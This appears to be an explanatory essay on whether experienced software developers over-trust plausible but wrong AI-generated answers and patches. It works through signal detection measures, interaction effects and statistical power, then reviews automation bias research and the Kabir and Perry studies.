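# Whether experienced developers over-trust plausible but wrong AI answers and patches

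## What it means for an experienced developer to over-trust a wrong answer

AI coding assistants answer programming questions and write or change code, and developers decide whether to keep the output. Some of it is plausible but wrong, meaning that it reads well and often runs or passes its tests but is incorrect or insecure. Developers over-trust the assistant when they accept such output too readily. People disagree about whether years of professional work prevent this, partly because they often measure different things.

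Suppose a web service has to open files for its users, but only files inside one folder, `/safedir`. An assistant proposes this patch (a change to existing code):

```python
if path.startswith("/safedir"):
    return open(path)
```

The check that a path starts with `/safedir` looks correct. A request for `/safedir/notes.txt` works and a request for `/etc/passwd` fails, so two sensible tests pass. But the check also allows `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, because that string starts with `/safedir`. In a path, `..` means "go up one folder", so the operating system opens `/etc/passwd`. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes nearly the same code as an example. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes a programmer accepting this same flaw from an assistant.

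MITRE recommends resolving the path before checking it, which removes every `..` and every symbolic link (a shortcut to another location). But GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, written for a tool that scans code for security flaws, gives an example in which a resolved path still wrongly passes a plain prefix check because the folder's name does not end in a slash. For instance, `/safedir-private/keys` starts with `/safedir` but is outside that folder. A reviewer who knows the `..` trick could see the call that resolves the path and approve a patch that is still vulnerable.

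It can be hard to decide which patches count as wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses "plausible but wrong" for patches that pass a benchmark's tests but fail stronger ones. Its reviewers were AI models, so only its definitions matter for human developers. By the paper's own analysis, for 32 of its 55 wrong patches the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks, so a reviewer who accepts one of those may be justified.

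### Trust and acceptance

Over-trust means accepting wrong AI output more readily than its quality and the available checks justify. A developer who reads a patch carefully and runs good tests can still merge a bug through bad luck, but merging the `/safedir` patch unread is over-trust when one extra test would have exposed the error.

This definition describes behaviour, but psychologists and philosophers treat trust as an attitude, as Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. In one influential model of trust in automation, "overtrust" is likewise the attitude of thinking better of a system than its capabilities deserve. Software engineering researchers often use these terms more loosely. Of the 58 articles in the critical review by Baltes and colleagues, only three defined trust, and some work equates it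 with how often developers accept suggestions.

Developers can accept an assistant's work without trusting the assistant. They may merge a patch because a deadline is close, out of automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself), or because they expect someone else to check it. Baltes and colleagues describe "trust laundering", in which weak trust in the AI turns into confidence that the tests and the code review will catch any problem. They also note that many developers distrust the accuracy of these tools but still use them. Whether bad code gets in depends on what developers accept, and a survey in which senior developers report less trust is only weak evidence of that.

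### Two claims that people run together

"Experienced developers over-trust AI" might mean two very different things: that experienced developers still accept many wrong outputs, or that they accept as many as beginners do.

Suppose senior developers accept 30% of wrong patches and juniors accept 50%. Experience then makes a difference, but seniors still accept many wrong patches, since 30% is a lot if the patches protect other people's files. If both groups accepted 2%, experience would make no difference, and over-trust would not be much of a problem.

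The claims also need different evidence. A study of professionals alone can show that they accept a lot of bad code, but showing that they do no better than beginners requires both groups to review the same patches under the same conditions. Readers of the first kind of study can easily come away believing the second claim.

### Catching more errors without judging better

The obvious measure of over-trust is the wrong-acceptance rate, which is the share of the wrong outputs a reviewer sees that the reviewer accepts. Its flaw is that a reviewer who rejects everything, even correct outputs, gets a perfect score of zero.

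Psychologists faced this problem long ago in memory research. In an article on signal detection theory in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, John Wixted describes someone who studies 25 faces and then says "yes, I saw that one" to all 25. That person could have an excellent memory, or total amnesia and a habit of saying yes. Researchers can tell which only by mixing new faces in with the old ones. Similarly, a study of code has to show people right patches as well as wrong ones.

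Signal detection theory then splits performance into two numbers. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells wrong patches from right ones:

d' = z(share of wrong patches rejected) − z(share of right patches rejected)

Strictness is how ready the reviewer is to reject anything at all:

strictness = ½ × [z(share of wrong patches rejected) + z(share of right patches rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas are based on a model in which every patch arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong patches arouse more on average than correct ones, but the amount varies within each group, and the two groups overlap. d' is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and a reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell the groups apart. The reviewer rejects any patch that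 arouses more suspicion than a certain threshold. Strictness describes how low that threshold is, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards rejecting.

(Strictness is the "criterion" c of the textbooks, but its sign depends on what one counts as a hit. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) a hit is a corrected error, so a strict checker has a negative c.)

Here are three invented reviewers:

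| Reviewer | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches rejected | d' | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Sceptical senior | 70% | 38% | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| More skilled senior | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Both seniors have a wrong-acceptance rate of 30%, compared with 50% for the junior. The sceptical senior's d' is within about 0.01 of the junior's, so that reviewer catches more wrong patches only by rejecting more patches of every kind, including correct ones. A study that showed people only wrong patches would make the seniors look equal and suggest that experience improves judgement, which would be mistaken for the sceptical senior.

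If each developer reviews 100 patches, 20 of them wrong, the junior accepts 10 wrong patches and rejects 16 good ones. Both seniors accept 6 wrong patches, but the sceptical one rejects about 30 good ones and the more skilled one rejects 16. The assumed share of wrong patches is plausible, since Shen and colleagues cite a set of strengthened tests that rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the top 30 coding agents on a well-known benchmark.

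Whether the sceptical senior is a better reviewer than the junior depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. If they are equally harmful, the junior does less harm, 26 units against about 36. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the senior does less, 90 units against 116. The break-even is at about 3.6 times. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule: a reviewer should demand more evidence before rejecting a patch when most patches are right or when rejections are very harmful, and less when misses are very harmful. A reviewer can therefore over-trust in two ways, either by being unable to tell good patches from bad ones, or by telling them apart tolerably well but still accepting too many for what is at stake. Telling people to be more careful might fix the second problem but probably does little for the first.

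The sceptical pattern also appears in real data. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed treating human oversight of AI as a detection task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 1,229 people in ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes, though none involved code. When the AI disagreed with people, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but took its advice only 34% of the time if it was right. These rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a strictness of about 0.63, so most of the apparent vigilance against wrong advice was a general reluctance to change one's mind. Scores for accuracy or for agreement with the AI cannot reveal this reluctance, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also argues.

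A participant who sees two wrong patches and rejects both has a rejection rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite, so d' has no usable value. The usual correction adds half a patch to the number of rejections and one to the total, which turns two out of two into 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. With so few patches, the correction strongly affects the estimate, so measuring one person's d' reasonably well requires many patches.

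### Whether experience protects against harm from the AI

Many studies do not ask for verdicts on patches at all. They have people write programs, some with an assistant and some without, and check whether the finished code is secure. A standard way to analyse the results is a logistic regression:

logit P(secure) = b0 + b1·AI + b2·experience + b3·(AI × experience)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. AI is 1 for people who had the assistant and 0 for the rest, and experience is 1 for seniors and 0 for juniors. The coefficient b1 is the assistant's effect on juniors, and b2 is how much better seniors do than juniors without it. The assistant's effect on seniors is b1 + b3, so b3, the interaction effect, is the difference between its effect on seniors and its effect on juniors.

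A made-up example shows why only b3 measures whether experience protects developers from the assistant's harm. In this example, 50% of juniors and 73% of seniors write secure code without AI, and the assistant makes secure code less likely, with b1 = −0.8. If b3 is 0, the assistant lowers those rates to 31% for juniors and 55% for seniors. Experienced developers would still write safer code with AI than juniors do, but the assistant would have cut both groups' odds of writing secure code by the same factor. If b3 were +0.8, seniors would stay at 73%, and experience would have protected them.

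(There is a wrinkle, since b3 compares odds and not percentage points. A senior group that starts at 95% and suffers the same cut in odds falls only to about 89%, which looks like protection. But its insecure answers have doubled.)

The regressions in two of the relevant studies leave out b3. Perry and colleagues include separate terms for access to the AI, having taken a security class and years of programming, but no term that multiplies access by experience. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) also omit that term in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, in which 159 developers built a small web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, with one standard deviation of extra experience raising the odds of passing a security check by 23% in the regression table (43% in one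 passage of the text). This is b2, estimated across all three groups together, and it supports their conclusion that Gemini does not fully replace programming experience. The model does not test whether experience changed Gemini's effect on people's code.

It is also not enough to find that the AI's harm was statistically significant for juniors but not for seniors, because the senior group might just have been smaller.

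### Why "no significant difference" often proves little

Suppose ten juniors and ten seniors each review one wrong patch, and eight juniors and five seniors accept it. The seniors' wrong-acceptance rate in this sample is 30 percentage points lower, which would matter a lot if it were real. But if experience made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.35 by Fisher's exact test, well above the customary threshold of 0.05.

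These data are too limited to show whether experience helps. A paper might report them as "no significant difference between juniors and seniors", which a careless reader might take to mean that experience does not help. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from seniors accepting 11 percentage points more than juniors to seniors accepting 60 points fewer. Even if juniors had accepted nine and seniors four, a gap of 50 points, the difference would just miss significance (p ≈ 0.057). With 40 people in each group, the original 80% and 50% would give a p of about 0.01.

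Jost and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 159 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference among their three groups, and that was only for the main effect of the AI. In a balanced study with two levels of experience, with and without AI, the estimate of b3 has twice the standard error of the estimate of the AI's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes roughly four times as many people. b3 matters most for the argument about experience but is also the hardest quantity to measure, and a study with a few dozen participants has little chance of estimating it precisely.

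### What counts as experience

Professional experience means years of paid software work, but studies usually record "years of programming." That may include school and hobby projects, so a student who started at twelve can report more years than a professional in their fifth year on the job.

Security expertise means training or work in software security, regardless of how long the person has been programming. A developer who has built user interfaces for fifteen years may never have had to think about `..` in a file path, while a student fresh from a security course might spot it at once. In the regression by Jost and colleagues, programming experience went with more secure code and security experience with slightly less secure code, though the latter result was not significant (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence that security training does harm, partly because the yes-or-no measure of security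 experience grouped people who had taken one course with people who had worked at security companies. Among participants with no AI, those without security experience scored 1.80 out of 5 and those with it scored 1.81. Among those with the paid Gemini, the scores were 2.68 without security experience and 2.00 with it. This pattern suggests an interaction, but it rests on groups of 19 and 31 people, and nobody tested it.

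Experience can also mean familiarity with the particular language, library or kind of bug. Even very senior developers can lack this, and developers may well turn to an assistant most when they do. One participant who was weak in JavaScript told Perry and colleagues, about working in it, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". Familiarity is hard to separate from seniority in the data, because people with long careers tend to have also spent a long time in their main language. Jost and colleagues asked about years of Python and years of development overall, found that the two were closely correlated (r = 0.78), and dropped the Python figure from their model. Their result for "programming experience" could therefore partly reflect familiarity with Python.

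## Three answers and the case for each

People tend to give one of three answers when asked whether experience keeps developers from trusting plausible but wrong code. Pessimists think it does not reliably do so. Optimists think it helps a good deal. Agnostics think the usual studies could not show whether it helps.

These views are easier to compare by what each one implies about the same hypothetical experiment. In it, 200 developers, from new graduates to people with twenty years in the job, each review 40 patches. Twenty patches are right, 10 are wrong but look clean and conventional, and 10 are wrong and look odd. The researchers warn half of the developers beforehand that the AI makes mistakes, then calculate each developer's sensitivity and strictness.

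### Experience gives no dependable protection

The pessimists' case begins with research on automation that long predates AI coding assistants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people who worked with automated systems and decision aids, and distinguished two problems. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. A developer who skims an agent's patch while writing their own code is at risk of it. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system did not raise it. A developer who asks an AI reviewer to look for security holes, gets a clean report and stops looking may miss a hole this way.

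Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If the same holds for code, a company cannot solve the problem by assigning all reviews to senior staff and reminding them to be careful. But the bias could still be much weaker in one group than in the other.

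*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did compare people with different amounts of experience. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. They gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

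| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

(The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.)

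So the most experienced radiologists did lose less accuracy. There were only five of them, but that probably doesn't explain the difference. When the AI was wrong, they were about 26 points more accurate than the beginners, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 13 to 38 points, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

Pessimists and optimists can both cite this result. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, clearly beat the beginners but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The moderately experienced group was only 5 points better than the beginners on those cases, although they were less inclined to follow AI suggestions that were too high. Every radiologist had the AI's suggestions throughout, so the experiment cannot separate resistance to bad advice from skill at reading mammograms.

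AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on another study, suggests that the harm happens through reduced attention. When the AI failed to flag cancers, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, and eye measurements showed that the readers looked at those cases less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation of both complacency and automation bias, which is based largely on where people direct their attention.

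There is also evidence from programming, much of it from the 1980s. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers rely on "programming plans", which are stock fragments such as a loop that keeps a running total. They proposed that experts also rely on "rules of discourse", which are conventions for combining plans, such as giving a variable a name that reflects its function. Détienne describes their test in *Expert Programming Knowledge*. Soloway and Ehrlich removed one line from a short program and asked people to fill the gap without telling them what the program was for. Some programs followed the conventions and others broke them. Experts did better than novices overall, but their performance dropped more than novices' did when a program broke the conventions. They also tended to write the conventional line where it was wrong.

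An earlier paper from the same group includes a good example. This is a program from Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, translated into Python:

```python
total = -99999
count = ____
while True:
    number = read_number()
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    if number == 99999:
        break
average = total / count
```

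The right answer is −1. The number 99999 marks the end of the input, but the program adds it to the total and counts it before stopping, so both variables have to start low enough to cancel it out. With the usual `count = 0`, the program runs but gives a believable wrong answer. For the inputs 4, 6 and 8, it reports an average of 4.5 instead of 6.

Three of the 44 student programmers who saw this version got it right, compared with 37 of the 47 who saw a more conventional version, in which `count = 0` was correct. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two programs, but the counts in its figure reproduce the test statistic it reports.) The three who succeeded on the odd version took about four minutes on average, while the 41 who failed took less than two and a half.

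Pessimists go further. If experts recognise a plan and fill in the details from memory, they at least have a chance to notice something unusual when code breaks the conventions. But when wrong code follows them, with sensible names and a normal loop, nothing looks unusual, and the expert may remember the correct version of the plan instead of reading what is on the screen. Language models are trained on a great deal of conventional code, so their mistakes will often look conventional too.

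Soloway and Ehrlich did not test this inference. Their participants completed programs rather than looking for errors. Doing badly on strange code is also different from missing errors in normal code.

Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, came closer to a test. They asked 162 people to predict the exact output of ten short Python programs. One program filtered two lists and then printed the numbers that the original lists had in common. In 22% of answers, people gave the numbers common to the filtered lists, perhaps because using the filtered lists seemed like the natural next step. More experience with Python made this error more likely, with each extra year raising its odds by 44%. (The paper prints the p-value as below 0.5, presumably a slip for 0.05.)

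But another of their programs, which is more like the code that worries pessimists, gave a result that goes against them. It computed a product and a sum in the standard way, except that some versions started the sum at 1 instead of 0, and one also started the product at 0 instead of 1. Hansen and colleagues expected experienced programmers to make more mistakes because the familiar code would lead them to assume the usual starting values, but they report no such effect. People scored worst on the version with the normal starting values, probably because they had to multiply out 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and keep track of the sum in their heads. This may not count heavily against the inference, since people have to trace every line to predict an exact output but not to review a patch.

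Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives reasons why a reviewer might not do that tracing. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably not work. But when an AI patch has already passed the automated tests, a reviewer can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. People are bad at noticing when they don't understand something. In research that Spinellis cites, they thought they understood devices such as can openers and sewing machines much better than they did.

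Spinellis also compares AI mistakes with human ones. Human programmers make mistakes through slips, overload and misread specifications, among other causes, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a decent chance of noticing them, especially an experienced reviewer. A language model generates what is probable, so even its faulty code looks right. By this argument, senior reviewers lose some of the advantage they have with human code. However, Spinellis thinks junior programmers are more at risk, because people with little skill tend to overrate themselves. The essay therefore supports the claim that everyone is vulnerable, though not equally, and it contains no new data on reviewers.

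In the imaginary experiment, cautious pessimists predict only that senior developers will accept a worrying share of the clean-looking wrong patches. Bolder pessimists predict that seniors will be hardly more sensitive than juniors on those patches, even if they do much better on the odd-looking ones. Both groups should expect the warning to barely improve anyone's sensitivity. If seniors' advantage were just as large on the clean-looking patches as on the odd-looking ones, that would seriously weaken the argument from conventions.

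### Experience helps

Optimists argue that experience teaches developers to check AI answers and patches carefully. Experienced developers have often seen code fail on empty lists, on odd characters in file names, or when two requests arrive at once, so they test those cases first. Many have also had to repair code they approved themselves, which makes them more willing to reject a doubtful patch.

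Research on how people read programs supports much of this. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, reports many studies in which experts recognised familiar patterns better than novices. It also reports that experts perform worse when code is not in the expected order. But it concludes that pattern recognition cannot fully explain the difference between experts and novices. Novices also have more trouble tracing what a program does as it runs, reading it in a sensible order and finding the relevant parts. Tracing especially matters here because it can expose an error in code that looks conventional.

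The experiment by Hansen and colleagues also supports the optimists more than it undercuts them. Each year of Python experience raised the odds of a perfect answer by 9% across all the programs. In one program, functions with names like `add_1` and `twice` seemed to change a number but left it as it was. About half of the participants got this wrong, but each year of Python experience cut the odds of the typical wrong answer by 29%. This code resembles a plausible but wrong patch because it looks as though it does one thing but does another. Hansen and colleagues conclude that experience helps where people have had reason to watch for a particular kind of error, and may hurt where they have not.

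The claim that seniors refuse more is the weakest part of the optimists' case, since it may only show that they are stricter.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the best-known account of when to expect experience to produce real judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which visible cues reliably go with outcomes, and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions well enough that some can spot a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it. Long-term political forecasters don't meet them, and experienced ones have done no better than people who read newspapers.

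Code review meets the conditions only in part. Code is regular, since the same program with the same input normally does the same thing. But a reviewer who judges code by eye also needs reliable visual cues. Clumsy names, copied blocks and inconsistent formatting may be decent signs that a human author was careless. If an assistant writes its wrong patches as neatly as its right ones, those cues no longer help tell them apart, and a reviewer who learned to use them may be worse off than one who never did. Running the code on awkward inputs does not depend on these cues.

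Feedback is even more uneven. If a patch crashes the program, the reviewer may hear about it within minutes. If it gives slightly wrong totals, someone may notice months later and never tell the reviewer. If it opens a security hole, there may be no feedback at all unless an attacker or a security researcher finds it. Suppose a developer approves 200 patches a year and 10 of them contain a security flaw. If people eventually discover one flaw in ten, and half of those discoveries get back to the reviewer, then the reviewer learns of one mistake every two years. After a decade they have approved 100 flaws and heard about five. (These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make security review resemble chess.)

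This is close to what Kahneman and Klein, following the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call a "wicked" environment, in which feedback misleads. Their example is a physician who had intuitions about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true. A reviewer whose bad approvals never cause visible trouble also gets undeserved confirmation, although checking the patch does not create the flaw.

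The likely result is what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, where a professional is skilled at some parts of the job and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse with signs of fraud. Similarly, a senior developer might be excellent at spotting a loop that runs once too often and mediocre at spotting a bad path check. The developer might not know about this weakness because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Confidence often depends on the consistency of the information rather than its quality, and a neat patch with a matching explanation is very consistent.

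So the optimists' best prediction is that experienced reviewers should have higher sensitivity, even on the clean-looking patches, and that their advantage should be greatest for bugs that usually fail soon and visibly. The advantage should be much smaller for security flaws, except among people with security expertise, who have had practice and feedback on those flaws. If experienced reviewers were stricter but no more sensitive on any type of bug, optimists would have to give up most of their case.

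### The usual studies cannot tell

Agnostics argue that the data cannot show which of the two previous arguments is right, because most studies include few professionals, measure experience crudely and lack statistical power. They can hold this view without denying anything in either argument.

Labels such as "experienced" cover very different people. The "advanced programmers" in Soloway and colleagues' study were students near the end of at least their second semester of programming. Hansen and colleagues' participants had programmed for 6.9 years on average, but 94 of the 162 had a year or less of Python. Neither study shows much about a professional with fifteen years in one language. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* notes that the studies it discusses of how programmers form mental models of code looked at either experts or novices, but never compared them.

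Years are also a poor measure of skill. Kahneman and Klein remark that some professionals are mediocre despite having as much experience as highly competent colleagues, and that peers can often tell which is which. A study that only asks about years cannot. The damage this does to the statistics is easy to underestimate. If years matter only through skill, then roughly:

observed correlation = (correlation of skill with true performance) × (correlation of years with skill) × √(reliability of the test)

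Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. It will be low if each person reviews only a few patches. Suppose skill correlates strongly, at 0.5, with catching wrong patches, years of experience correlate at 0.4 with skill, and reliability is 0.5. The expected correlation between years of experience and measured performance is then only about 0.14. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% power takes about 390 people, compared with about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. A typical small study would therefore probably find "no significant effect of experience" even if skill were very important.

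A narrow range of experience makes any effect of experience even harder to detect. If nearly everyone in a sample has between two and five years, there is little variation to relate to other measures. It therefore matters a great deal who took part in the widely cited studies by Kabir and colleagues and by Perry and colleagues.

Even a huge study couldn't randomly assign people to have twenty years of experience. Senior developers are older, learned to program differently and may use AI tools for different tasks. Some of their weaker colleagues have left the profession. If seniors did better, it might be because experience taught them to catch errors, or because developers who were already good at catching errors tend to stay in the profession longer. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a manager deciding who should review patches, but it matters a lot to anyone hoping that today's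 juniors will grow out of over-trust.

Agnosticism has limits, though, because even small studies can rule out very large effects. If juniors accepted 80% of wrong patches and seniors 10%, two groups of ten people would usually be enough to show the difference. So if small studies that measure experience directly keep finding no clear difference, experience is probably not a near-complete defence, though it might still help.

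Agnostics predict that if twenty teams ran small versions of the imaginary experiment, with 30 people and a handful of patches each, the results would vary widely and some would point in opposite directions. If the small studies all agreed closely, there would be less reason to be agnostic. Agnostics also predict that a direct test of relevant skill, such as performance on similar bugs without AI, would predict people's sensitivity much better than years of programming would. They make no prediction about who would win the full experiment.

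### Where the answers part

The disagreement is over a few questions of fact. One is whether professionals accept insecure code that an assistant offers them while they are busy programming, a situation Oh and colleagues set up. If most do, the cautious pessimists are right, but only a comparison with beginners could settle the optimists' claim.

Judging machine-generated patches should suit experienced developers better, because they know their job is to look for faults, usually have the bug report, and can run the code. If seniors still do no better than juniors, distraction is hard to blame, and the pessimists' argument about conventional-looking code becomes much stronger. If seniors do much better when judging patches than while programming, attention is probably the main problem.

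In surveys, senior developers often report less trust in AI, and optimists tend to treat this distrust as protection. It supports the optimists' case only if it leads to better checks. Distrust could instead simply make developers stricter, or have no effect on what they accept.

The views also differ on why people miss errors, which affects the remedy. If reviewers aren't looking, they need fewer patches to review or more time for each. If they look but see what they expect, predicting what the code will do before running it may help. If they don't know that `..` in a file path can lead outside a folder, they need to learn that, because more time or vigilance won't make up for not knowing it.

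It is also unclear how far results from older models apply to current ones. As assistants improve, wrong answers become rarer and probably harder to spot, so reviewers get less practice at finding them and have more reason to relax. But developers have also had years to learn how these tools fail. Optimists expect that experience to outweigh the loss of practice and vigilance, and pessimists expect the opposite. Agnostics would want the same people to review output from old and new models before believing either side.

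## The two most cited studies and who took part in them

People who say that programmers over-trust AI usually cite two experiments. In one, programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and often missed its mistakes. In the other, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than programmers without one. Most participants in both experiments were students, so the results are only indirect evidence about experienced developers.

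### ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Who Answers It Better?*, took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They deliberately mixed popular questions with obscure ones, and questions from before ChatGPT's release with newer ones. Two of the researchers then labelled the answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answer and other online sources. This took about 216 hours of work. They found errors in 52% of the answers. (Their counts of 248 correct and 259 incorrect answers add up to only 507. 269 incorrect answers would give the 52%.)

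An answer counted as incorrect if any statement in it was wrong, so the errors varied a lot in seriousness. Of the incorrect answers, 54% had conceptual errors, which mostly means they didn't address the question. Factual errors, such as claiming that a library function solves a problem when it doesn't, appeared in 36%, and faulty code in 28%. Milder errors included misused terminology, which appeared in 12%. For instance, some Python code was labelled "perl", and accepting an answer with no other flaw would hardly count as over-trust.

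Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer would catch automatically, while 48% were faulty logic and 39% were wrong uses of a library or function. ChatGPT was also incorrect more often on unpopular questions (58%) than on popular ones (45%), so it was less reliable where developers would find it harder to get help elsewhere.

### Twelve people and 56 pairs of answers

The widely quoted figures about people come from a much smaller part of the study, which had 12 participants. Seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a software engineer from industry. Eight rated themselves as proficient programmers, three as competent and one as a beginner.

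The participants took a survey covering eight of the questions. Each question came with ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer, in random order and in the same format. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight. The participants rated both answers, chose the one they preferred, guessed which came from a machine, and said which was incorrect, if either was. They could run the code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes in total and completed about five questions each, which produced 56 rated pairs.

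Participants failed to identify the incorrect answer 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. (An early abstract of the paper gives 39% as the share of preferences, which makes the first two figures easy to confuse.)

Most of ChatGPT's answers in the survey were wrong, so the 77% is weaker evidence of over-trust than it seems. If participants had ignored correctness and picked among ChatGPT's answers at random, about 62.5% of their picks would have been wrong. The smallest counts that give 77.27% are 17 out of 22, and with those counts random picking would produce at least 17 wrong answers about 11% of the time. The 62.5% is also uncertain, because everyone saw the questions in the same order and most people did not finish, so the early questions count for more. If ChatGPT's answers to four of the first five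 questions were wrong, the share of wrong picks expected from random picking would be near 80%, and the apparent preference for wrong answers would disappear.

Even so, the participants were not good at spotting errors. If they had been, they would have preferred ChatGPT mainly when it was right, and the share of wrong answers among their picks would have been well below the base rate. They did rate the human answers as more correct, giving them an average of 4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

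The published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of answers out of the 56 pairs. A share of 34.82% would be 19.5 answers, and 39.34% would be about 22.03 (22 out of 56 rounds to 39.29%). Kabir and colleagues may have averaged each participant's own percentage, which would explain the fractions. Without the counts, nobody can calculate a proper confidence interval for the 39%. If participants judged about 35 wrong answers (five-eighths of 56), a simple 95% interval would run from about 25% to 56%. The true uncertainty is greater because the same dozen people judged the same few questions.

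The 39% is the closest thing in the study to a wrong-acceptance rate, but it may not carry over to ordinary work. It could be too low because participants saw an accepted human answer next to ChatGPT's and were asked outright whether either was incorrect, help that a developer alone with a chatbot doesn't get. It could be too high because they had about four minutes per question and a mistake wouldn't break anything of theirs. The researchers also don't report how often participants flagged ChatGPT's correct answers as incorrect, so the results can't show whether those who caught wrong answers were good at spotting errors or just quick to call answers incorrect.

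### Whether knowing the topic helped

When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 mentioned how logical, thorough and readable ChatGPT's explanations were, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Participants had also rated their expertise in the topic of each question, such as C++ or PHP, so the researchers could check the second explanation. A chi-square test found no significant relation between self-rated expertise and overlooking incorrect answers.

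The test was about familiarity with a topic rather than years in the job, so the result isn't evidence that experience is no help. Only one participant was a professional, so the study could not compare professionals with non-professionals.

The test provides little evidence even about familiarity. Participants could skip topics they didn't know, which probably removed some of the cases where ignorance would have hurt most. If about 35 wrong answers were split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar topics, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting only a very large difference, such as people missing 62% of the errors on unfamiliar topics and 17% on familiar ones. It would probably not have detected an effect if familiarity halved the rate of missed errors. The null result is still some evidence against the idea that people who know the language almost never miss errors.

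### Java developers who mostly preferred ChatGPT

A similar study, led by a different Kabir, is much more favourable to ChatGPT. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023) showed 30 Java developers ten pairs of answers each, one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow, without saying which was which. The developers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of the 300 comparisons.

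Worryingly, developers' preference for a ChatGPT answer had a correlation of only 0.26 with how correct they thought it was, compared with 0.70 for readability and 0.73 for informativeness. One could conclude that developers choose answers for readability and don't much care whether they are true.

That conclusion goes too far, because the 0.26 is a correlation with the developers' own opinions about correctness (correct, unsure or incorrect), and nobody compared their preferences with an independent grade. The researchers thought that none of the answers in their full set of 130 questions was fundamentally wrong, and the developers labelled ChatGPT's answer correct 231 times out of 300. If nearly all the answers are correct, correctness can't explain much about which one people prefer. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues also suggest this explanation. Their study therefore shows that people like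 readable answers, but it offers almost no evidence on whether people accept wrong ones.

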